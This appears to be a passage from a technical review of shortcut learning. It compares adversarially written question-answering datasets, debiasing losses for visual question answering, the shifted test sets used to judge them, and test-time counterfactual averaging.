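The gain from training on these questions has to be measured against a retrained model, not the copy of RoBERTa that the question writers fooled. That copy scored 5.9 on the test questions, while copies retrained on the same SQuAD data with different random seeds averaged 26.7. Retraining alone therefore adds about 21 points, because many of the questions depend on quirks of the original copy.

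Training on adversarial questions alone lowers a model's score on ordinary SQuAD questions. The drop is larger when the questions were written to fool a stronger model, rising from 2.8 points for BiDAF to 10.7 for RoBERTa. It disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without the adversarial questions, and its score on the questions written to fool RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to between 42.4 and 45.9.

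The model also has to be strong enough to learn from hard questions. BiDAF scored 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but only about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets.

### A randomized comparison

SQuAD's questions came from different workers, at a different time and under different instructions, any of which could explain part of the difference between the training sets. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed this problem by randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar language model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model.

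All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, which took two to three minutes. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of that writer's checked questions were wrong.

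Unlike Bartolo and colleagues, they also kept the questions that the adversary answered correctly. This let them make three training sets of equal size for each adversary. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the "fooled" set got those three, the "tried to fool" set got three chosen at random from all five, and the "ordinary" set got three from the writers who worked without a model. Each set for BERT had about 11,300 training questions.

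The table shows RoBERTa's exact match scores after training on each set for BERT. The last row averages the paper's results on 12 outside datasets from sources such as news, school exams and biomedical articles.

| Test questions | Ordinary | Tried to fool BERT | Fooled BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartolo and colleagues, against BiDAF | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Bartolo and colleagues, against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
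| Bartolo and colleagues, against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Average of 12 outside datasets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

On the three adversarial tests, models trained on the fooled set scored 6.3, 10.2 and 9.1 points higher than models trained on the ordinary set. (The paper's text gives 6.2, 9.3 and 9.1.) Training on the fooled set gave lower scores on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. The exception was DROP, whose builders had also used a model to reject easy questions.

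BERT lost even more, averaging 33.2 on the outside datasets after training on the ordinary set and 23.4 after training on the questions that had fooled a model. The gap was over 10 points on seven of the 12 datasets, though the text says six. Training on questions that had fooled ELECTRA did less harm, with RoBERTa averaging 43.4, compared with 45.6 for the matching ordinary set.

Kaushik and colleagues noticed that the "tried to fool" sets typically worked better than the "fooled" sets, and suggested that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. The fooled sets may do worse partly because faulty questions collect in them. One question that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks for two things although the answer has to be a single span.

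A gap in coverage is another likely cause. The two development sets for BERT have 1,130 questions each. In the ordinary set, 148 questions ask "when", compared with 50 in the set of questions that fooled BERT. Writers had little reason to ask about dates if BERT usually found them, so a model trained on questions that fooled BERT gets less practice with a very common kind of question.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

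Bartolo and colleagues report that models trained on adversarial questions generalize well to ordinary ones, while Kaushik and colleagues usually found a loss. Much of this conflict disappears when the questions were written against models of similar strength. Bartolo and colleagues' best results come from questions written against BiDAF, an older and weaker model than either of those Kaushik and colleagues used. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, BERT trained on questions written against BERT scored 7.0 points lower on SQuAD and 2.5 lower on Natural Questions than BERT trained on SQuAD. Both studies also found gains on DROP, which should count as an adversarial test.

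The training sets were similar in size (10,000 and about 11,300 questions), so size can't explain much of the difference in results. The baselines and passages differ more. Bartolo and colleagues compared their questions with SQuAD's, most of which closely follow the passage, and a model trained on SQuAD's questions may be easy to beat on other datasets. They also tested on SQuAD, which has the same kind of passages as their training data. Kaushik and colleagues' outside datasets include kinds of text that neither group of question writers had worked from.

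The choice of test matters most when the adversarial questions are added to a larger dataset. Kaushik and colleagues added theirs to 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. On held-out questions from that source, RoBERTa's exact match barely changed (73.5 before and 72.6 after adding the fooled set), which agrees with what Bartolo and colleagues found on SQuAD. But on the 12 outside datasets, the averages were:

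| Training data | Average exact match |
| --- | --- |
| Original questions only | 46.6 |
| With ordinary questions | 47.7 |
| With questions that tried to fool BERT | 47.0 |
| With questions that fooled BERT | 42.2 |

Bartolo and colleagues report the results of combined training only for SQuAD and their own adversarial sets, so their results would not reveal a similar loss on other datasets. ELECTRA's results for combined training are not useful here because many of them are identical to BERT's in the paper's table, which looks like a copying error.

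Kaushik and colleagues used random assignment, so their study is the better evidence on whether adversarial writing helps more than ordinary writing. But the adversarial groups had both a live model and a bonus, so the study can't separate their effects. It also covers only two strong adversaries and one round of writing. Bartolo and colleagues used the same protocol with three adversaries, which makes their study better evidence on how the adversary's strength matters. However, it can't isolate the effect of having an adversary at all.

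These results are a reason not to keep only the questions that fooled a strong adversary when training a general-purpose reading model. Keeping the writers' other questions as well avoids most of the loss in performance and requires no extra data collection.

### Many rounds against an improving model

A single round of collecting these questions can create the opposite of the original artifact. Suppose the adversary answers "2" to every counting question. Every counting question that fools it has a different answer, so a model trained only on the new dataset can learn never to answer "2". If the researchers update the adversary with the new data and collect another round, writers can fool it by asking how many dogs are in a picture of two dogs, which adds questions with the answer "2" to the dataset.

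*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), an early test of repeated rounds, describes three rounds of 1,000 examples for detecting offensive language, with the model updated after each round. According to Kaushik and colleagues, people found the resulting models harder to fool than models trained on ordinary data.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds, using only ten paragraphs as premises to keep this affordable. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round in each of three conditions: without a model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. They earned a bonus for a hypothesis only if it fooled the model and other workers then agreed on its label.

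The test consisted of about 980 hypotheses that researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs without a model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model condition scored 84.4%, and people scored 93.2%. The model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. But the model trained on ordinary data scored higher after the first four rounds, which fits the disappointing results of Kaushik and colleagues' single round.

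The advantage also appears in a model that the writers didn't face. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the same data, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. It made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with the ordinary data, a smaller gain than the original 26%.

The updated-model data also seems to contain fewer artifacts, though accuracy alone overstates the improvement. A hypothesis-only model scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the updated-model data. Always choosing the more common label would score 58.5% and 54.6%, respectively, so the model's lead over that baseline shrank only from 16.9 to 15.1 points.

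On two outside inference tests, one of them HANS, the model was about as accurate after training in all three conditions as it had been before. Twenty rounds taught it more about ten paragraphs, with roughly 700 examples for each, but did not make it noticeably better at inference elsewhere. The adversarial examples also cost about twice as much each, so a builder with a small budget would probably do better with ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues call for similar experiments on question answering.

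### Letting a model write the adversarial questions

A cheaper option is to train a model to imitate the human writers. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) starts from AdversarialQA, the dataset Bartolo and colleagues collected. It picks a Wikipedia passage, uses one model to select likely answers in it, and uses a second to write a question for each answer. Question-answering models trained with different random seeds then answer the questions, and their agreement determines which questions to discard or relabel.

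The question-writing model worked best when it was trained on a mixture of 10,000 SQuAD questions and the adversarial ones. In a check of 30 questions from each version, 93% were valid with the mixture and 77% with the adversarial questions alone, a difference of only five questions. Most of the invalid questions were well-formed but didn't match the intended answer.

The human adversarial questions influenced what the generator wrote. When the generator had learned from both SQuAD and the human questions, RoBERTa trained on about 87,600 generated questions scored 44.1 on the questions written to fool BERT. It scored 32.3 when the generator had learned only from SQuAD. But the generated questions were no substitute for human ones. RoBERTa scored 65.3 when it trained on SQuAD and the human adversarial questions.

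Adding generated questions to the human ones worked best. It beat the best previous F1 score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 points and improved results on nine of the 12 outside datasets. New crowdworkers fooled the resulting models in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. This is stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because the workers could adapt their questions to the model. But the generated questions also greatly enlarged the training set, so the gains on outside datasets don't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized sets.

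### Questions written against recent models

All of these training results come from models from 2020 or earlier, but people can still write questions that much newer models get wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used adversarially written trivia questions in a tournament where people and AI systems played on the same teams. The 16 systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly.

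The writers tried to write questions that were hard for both people and models, and used indirect references that models often misread. One question began with a description of a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat. An AI player answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was "Christ".

These questions were for testing, not training, so they don't show whether training on them would make a current model more reliable. The tournament's models are also no longer the strongest available. A builder considering such training should first run a small version of Kaushik and colleagues' experiment on a current model, comparing the result with training on an equal number of ordinary questions.

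### Is such a test fair to the model the writers fooled?

A test set made up of one model's failures is a biased basis for ranking models. Phang and colleagues showed this for datasets filtered with AFLite, and also ran smaller experiments on AdversarialQA and on ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool models. When the adversary (the model the examples were chosen to fool) was stronger, scores generally fell, but the adversary's own score fell disproportionately.

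Bartolo and colleagues' results contain an example. The table shows F1 scores for BERT and RoBERTa, both retrained on the full SQuAD training set:

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SQuAD | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Written against BiDAF | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| Written against BERT | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 28.9 | 26.7 |

RoBERTa outperforms BERT on the questions written against BiDAF, which is the fairest of the three adversarial comparisons because neither RoBERTa nor BERT was the adversary. RoBERTa's lead doubles on the questions written against BERT, but it scores slightly below BERT on the questions written against RoBERTa. The models compared are retrained copies, so the bias affects a whole type of model and not just the copy that the writers fooled. That copy is guaranteed to have an exact match score of 0, because the procedure rejects every question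 it answers correctly.

The adversary also influences which skills the test covers. In the samples that Bartolo and colleagues labeled, 11% of the questions written against BiDAF involve a comparison, versus 1% of those written against BERT and 3% against RoBERTa. Being good at comparisons would therefore raise a model's score more on the BiDAF questions than on the other two sets, regardless of how well the model reads in general.

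The questions are still useful as a test. If other people can answer them, each failure is a real one that an average SQuAD score in the high 80s would have hidden. But the failure rate on such a test doesn't estimate how often a model will fail in use, because the writers were looking for failures.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as adversaries, which makes the test depend less on the quirks of any one model. Testers who want to rank models should also leave the adversaries and closely related models out of the ranking, or report scores separately for the questions written against each adversary. If two models change order from one set of questions to another, as BERT and RoBERTa do, the test doesn't show which is better.

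## Changing the training objective, and the shifted test sets used to judge it

Balancing, filtering and adversarial examples all change the data. A developer can also keep the data and change the training loss, so that a model gains less from using the shortcut. Most of these methods add a second, deliberately weak model that can learn only the shortcut. In VQA, where the shortcut is a language prior, the weak model receives the question without the photograph. The changed loss then gives the main model little reward for answers the weak model already gets right.

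### Product of experts

The simplest way to combine the two models is to multiply their probabilities. If the weak model gives answer $a$ the probability $b(a)$ and the main model gives it $p(a)$, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,b(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,b(a')}.$$

The developer first trains the weak model and freezes it, then trains the main model to minimize the cross-entropy of $\hat{p}$. At test time, the developer drops the weak model and uses $p$ alone.

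Suppose a question begins "How many", the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the weak model puts 0.6 on "2" and 0.2 on each of the others. At the start, the main model gives each answer one third, so the combined probabilities equal the weak model's. As before, the gradient is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined | Gradient, main model alone | Gradient, combined |
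| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "2" | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| "3" | 1.10 | 1.61 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A photograph of three dogs now changes the main model twice as much as a photograph of two. For the three-dog photograph, the main model also has to outweigh the weak model's higher probability for "2". If the main model puts 0.6 on "3" and 0.2 on each of the other answers, the combined probabilities of "2" and "3" are both 43%, so the loss still pushes the main model toward "3".

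If the weak model has learned the true answer frequencies for the question, the loss is lowest when $p(a)$ is proportional to $P(a \mid \text{question, photograph})/b(a)$. When the photograph is too blurry to reveal anything, the numerator equals $b(a)$, so the main model gives all three answers the same probability instead of favoring "2". This lowers its score on an ordinary test set, where "2" would have been the best guess.

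The correction can also go too far. If the formula uses $b(a)^2$ instead of $b(a)$, the best main model for the blurry photograph assigns a probability of only 14% to "2" and 43% to each of the other answers. It has learned to avoid "2", which is as much a shortcut as preferring it.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's Learned-Mixin (2019) learns what exponent to put on the weak model's probabilities for each question. A variant, Learned-Mixin+H, adds a penalty to prevent training from removing the weak model's influence. Another method, RUBi, uses a question-only model to change how much each question counts in the loss.

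### An adversary that answers from the question

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, use the weak model differently. A VQA model converts the question into a list of numbers, its question encoding, and combines this with an encoding of the photograph. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attach a small question-only network, the adversary, to the question encoding. The adversary learns to answer as well as it can, while the question encoder learns to make it fail:

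$$\min_{\text{VQA model}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_{\text{VQA}} - \lambda L_{\text{Q}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{VQA}}$ is the VQA model's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{Q}}$ is the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the question encoder. If the adversary can answer "2" just from "How many" in the encoding, training changes the encoder to make that harder.

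A high $\lambda$ also removes useful information. The encoding may no longer show that a "What color" question calls for a color. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore add a second term, which rewards the VQA model for being more certain with the photograph than the adversary is without it. It is reasonable for the model to favor "blue" for the color of the sky before it processes the photograph, as long as the photograph can change the answer.

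### VQA-CP: a test with different answer frequencies

Guessing "2" can raise a model's score on an ordinary test set, so most of this research relied on VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), which Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They pooled VQA's training and validation questions and grouped them by question type and correct answer, so that "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group. They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

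VQA-CP v2 applies this to the balanced VQA v2. It has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The table compares models trained and tested on VQA v2 with the same models trained and tested on VQA-CP v2, in percent:

| Model | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Number questions, VQA v2 | Number questions, VQA-CP v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 26.95 | 11.70 |
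| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 30.97 | 11.63 |
| Simple model with photograph | 51.61 | 19.73 | 34.41 | 11.39 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 34.55 | 11.14 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 37.47 | 11.96 |

All the models lost more than 20 points overall. On VQA-CP's number questions, the three models with the photograph scored between 11.1% and 12.0%, about the same as the 11.7% for a program that always gives the most common training answer. (That program would score zero if the ten people who answered each question always agreed.)

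These drops overstate how much the models ignore photographs. If every "How many" question with the answer "2" goes to the test set, a model learns from the training data that "2" is almost never right after "How many". A model that has learned this rule will fail even if it can count correctly. The test measures whether a model can overcome misleading training data, which is harder than using the photograph when the training data are not misleading.

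Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model that recognizes what is in the photograph separately from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it extends. Changed training objectives later raised scores further. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, collected the published VQA-CP v2 results and ran their own version of UpDown, a standard model that attends to detected objects:

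| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDown | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

The gains are mostly on questions with few plausible answers. Based on the scores, yes/no and number questions make up about 44% of the test set but account for about 87% of Learned-Mixin+H's gain over UpDown.

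Grand and Belinkov (2019) had found a similar imbalance in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*. They added the question-only adversary to another model and held out a tenth of the training data, where the answer frequencies had not changed. On the first version of VQA-CP, the accuracies were:

| | Shifted test, yes/no | Shifted test, number | Shifted test, other | Held-out training questions, all |
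| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without adversary | 42.58 | 14.16 | 42.71 | 65.79 |
| With adversary | 77.64 | 13.21 | 26.97 | 46.94 |

The adversary helped only with yes/no questions. It slightly lowered the score on number questions, so the model hadn't learned to count, and it lowered the score on the held-out questions by almost 19 points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported losses of only 1 to 4 points on the ordinary datasets, and Grand and Belinkov couldn't explain the difference. When they looked at individual answers, they found that the model often ignored important words in the question. Training was also unstable, and on VQA-CP v2 the adversary helped only when they introduced it gradually.

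### High scores from inverted frequencies

Teney and colleagues showed that a program can do well on much of VQA-CP without using the photograph. Because each group of questions goes entirely to training or to test, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. Their program draws an answer at random, weighting each one by the inverse of its training frequency for that type of question. If the training answers were 60% "2", 30% "1" and 10% "3", it would answer "2" 11% of the time, "1" 22% and "3" 67%.

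They also tested two changes to UpDown. One ruled out the model's own first choice. The other, a random-image penalty, paired each training question with a photograph from a different question and penalized the model for giving the original answer a high probability. The last column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions, all |
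| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDown | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Random guesses from inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| UpDown without its first choice | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| UpDown with random-image penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

The random guesser beat every published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison on yes/no and number questions. It answers number questions only with "1", "2" or "3", yet it scored 49.30% on them, compared with 31.12% for Learned-Mixin+H.

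The random-image penalty may discourage blind guessing, but it also rewards inversion, because a model shown a mismatched photograph gets the lowest average penalty by preferring the rarest answer for that question type. In the "How many" example, the average penalty is 0.6 for always answering "2" and 0.2 for always answering "3".

Teney and colleagues criticize three common practices:

- Many methods exploit how VQA-CP was built, by design or by accident. Some use the very question types that define the split.
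- VQA-CP has no validation set, so researchers usually choose settings by their test scores. This favors settings that happen to invert the frequencies, even if nobody intended it.
- To check accuracy on ordinary data, researchers retrain the model on VQA v2. Its answers are more balanced, so there is less to invert and the damage hardly shows. The random-image penalty cost 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2, but 10.5 points on the held-out questions.

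These objections weaken the case for the published gains, but they don't prove that every method merely inverts answer frequencies. The remaining questions ("other" in the tables) have so many possible answers that inverting frequencies gains almost nothing. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on those questions, a mild random-image penalty raised the VQA-CP score from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered the held-out score from 59.14% to 56.89%. Another method, unshuffling, gained 4.7 points on the shifted test and lost 0.8 on the held-out questions. That is the best sign of real improvement in their comparison, though unshuffling also works best on VQA-CP when it uses the question types that define the split.

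They recommend testing one trained model on both shifted and held-out data, and focusing on the "other" questions. The second recommendation doesn't help someone trying to stop a model from answering "2" by default, because it leaves out counting questions. A builder could instead prepare several test sets with different shares of "2" and hide those shares from whoever chooses the settings. A model that avoids "2" would then fail on the sets where "2" is common.

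### Gains from looking in random places

A separate group of methods trains models to use the right part of the photograph. HINT trains a model so that the regions people consider important for a question have the most influence on its answer. SCR, a related method, penalizes the model when unimportant regions have more influence than important ones. Both raised VQA-CP accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

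Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately wrong regions. UpDown scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2 in their experiments. With each method added, the accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
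| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, chosen once | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of region made no significant difference, so the gain can't have come from directing the model to the right one. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularization, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 questions also fell. A model that fits VQA-CP's training data less closely also learns the misleading answer frequencies in that data less well.

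To test this explanation, they removed the regions and added a penalty that pushes the model's score for every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. This penalty contains no information about where to look or which answer is right. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9%.

The human annotations had some effect, since models trained on relevant regions relied on those regions more often than the other versions did. But even in these models, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

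Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, partly defend visual grounding methods. A VQA model often receives an object detector's output instead of the photograph itself. If the detector missed the relevant object, training the model to rely on that object's region can't help. Reich and Schultz report that grounding methods can be much more effective when the relevant information is present. This is a reason to keep working on such methods, but it doesn't show that the earlier VQA-CP gains came from better grounding, since random regions produced equal gains.

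Shrestha and colleagues tested only HINT and SCR, so their experiment does not show whether product of experts works in the same way. The experiment does suggest a control for any new method, which is to replace its supposedly useful information with noise and see whether the gain disappears.

### Shortcuts that combine words and objects

VQA-CP changes only the relation between question types and answers. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that use both the question and the image. For example, the answer is "tennis" for 98% of the 667 training questions that contain "what" and "sport" and come with an image in which an object detector finds a racket. This rule gives the wrong answer when the question is about a soccer field in the background.

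They found such rules automatically:

1. List the words in each VQA v2 training question, the objects detected in its photograph, and its answer.
2. Search for combinations of words, objects and an answer that occur together in at least about eight training examples.
3. Turn each combination into a rule that predicts the answer from the words and objects. Keep the rule if it is right at least 30% of the time and no simpler or more accurate rule makes it redundant.

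This produced about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. The counterexample set, VQA-CE, consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions form an "easy" set, where at least one rule is right. Unlike VQA-CP, VQA-CE needs no retraining, so a developer can apply it to any model trained on VQA v2.

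The table shows percentage scores on these sets for UpDown and several debiased versions of it after ordinary training on VQA v2. The first column gives their scores when trained and tested on VQA-CP v2 instead.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2, all | Counterexamples | Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDown | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 |
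| Learned-Mixin+H with synthetic examples | 58.95 | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 |
| Random-image penalty | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 |

Methods that gained up to 19 points on VQA-CP gained at most half a point on the counterexamples, which could easily be variation between training runs. Learned-Mixin+H gained 0.4 points on the counterexamples but lost 3.6 on the easy questions, the kind of loss to expect from a method that gives up correct guesses.

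The methods' failure here isn't surprising. A weak model that gets only the question can't learn the racket rule, so product of experts doesn't discourage the main model from using it. VQA v2's balanced image pairs had also already weakened the patterns that such a weak model can learn. A fairer test of the idea would use a weak model built from the mined rules.

The 43-point gap between UpDown's scores on easy questions and counterexamples also overstates its reliance on these rules, because questions with unusual answers are often harder and a mislabeled question is likely to contradict every rule. Individual rules provide better evidence. UpDown answered "skateboarding" to all 31 questions that contained the words "what", "this" and "sport" and had a skateboard in the photograph, including the few for which that was wrong. A question-only model never gave that answer. But Dancette and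 colleagues chose the rules that best matched the models' answers, so these examples don't show how common this behavior is.

### When the test shares the shortcut

Few public reading comprehension tests target a known shortcut, as Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) complain in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*. Researchers often train a model on SQuAD and test it on another question-answering dataset instead. This assumes that a shortcut learned from SQuAD will fail on the other dataset.

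Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They ranked five popular SQuAD-trained models and several they had trained themselves by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking the only entity of the right type. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from SQuAD questions the shortcut can answer to those it can't.

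The table's first column of numbers gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings, so a high value means the dataset favors models that rely less on shortcuts. For the second column, the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts. A higher number means more reliance.

| Dataset | Agreement when used as a test (τ) | Shortcut reliance when used for training |
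| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

(The paper gives two values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA. It also credits AdversarialQA to Jia and Liang, although Bartolo and colleagues' dataset has that name, so it is unclear which one the researchers used.)

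SearchQA and Natural Questions were worse than SQuAD's validation set at indicating how much a model relied on shortcuts. The model with the highest accuracy on Natural Questions or NewsQA could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

One reason is that datasets share shortcuts. RoBERTa-Large also learned SQuAD's shortcuts from other datasets, so a test set from a different source can fail to reveal a shortcut, just as an ordinary test set can.

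Shared shortcuts don't fully explain how well a dataset works as a test. Training on TriviaQA produced one of the most shortcut-dependent models, yet TriviaQA was the best test. The measurement may overstate that dependence. Questions on which a shortcut fails tend to be harder, and a TriviaQA-trained model may lose more accuracy on them because SQuAD questions are unfamiliar to it. The rankings also cover few models, so modest differences in τ mean little. Before relying on an outside dataset, a tester should check whether the suspected shortcut works there, for example by scoring a program that uses only that shortcut.

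### Averaging over edited cues

Someone who uses a finished model may be unable to retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, change the input instead. For each test example, they make one copy for every possible value of the misleading cue, get the model's prediction on each copy, and average the results:

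$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s).$$

Here $x_s$ is the example edited to have cue value $s$, $M(x_s)$ is the model's probability for one of two labels, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the weights are fixed and the edits change only the cue, the result doesn't depend on the original example's cue value.

One of their tasks is to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. Suppose one gender makes up 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys in the training data, and the job-related content of a biography makes "attorney" 70% likely. Under the paper's assumptions, the model gives "attorney" a probability of 11% for the version of the biography with that gender and 98% for the version with the other. The unweighted average is 54%, which no longer depends on the person's gender but isn't the correct 70%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions,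 averaging with fixed weights still ranks examples correctly even though the probabilities are off.

Better weights can correct the probabilities, and they can sometimes be estimated from the likelihood the model assigns to each edited text. The full method, Select-CTTA, uses unlabeled examples to check whether these estimates look reliable, and uses equal weights if they don't.

Their other task is to judge whether a solution to a math problem is correct, when the cue is a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct." They fine-tuned six open language models on data with a 95% association between cue and label, then reversed the association in the test. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gets 0.5:

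| Fine-tuning | Task | Unedited input | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input text and label | Math | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Input text and label | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Label only | Math | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Label only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| None | Math | 0.113 | 0.609 | not applicable |
| None | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | not applicable |

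A score of 0.062 means the model ranked nearly everything backwards because it followed the opinion sentence. Averaging removed most of that effect and often worked nearly as well as retraining on balanced data. But averaging can't give a model a skill it lacks. Without fine-tuning, the models scored 0.609 on math, not far above guessing.

The user has to know the shortcut and its possible values in advance, and needs a reliable way to change only the cue. Simple rules were enough for the opinion sentences, but the gender edits required another language model. The method also takes more compute to run because it needs at least one prediction for every cue value.

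Both tasks have only two labels, and Matton and colleagues didn't test counting or questions about images. For multiple-choice questions, averaging over different orders of the options is a special case of the method, and other researchers already use it to counter a preference for one position. The habit of answering "2" is harder to treat this way because the cue is the phrase "How many", and replacing it changes the question.
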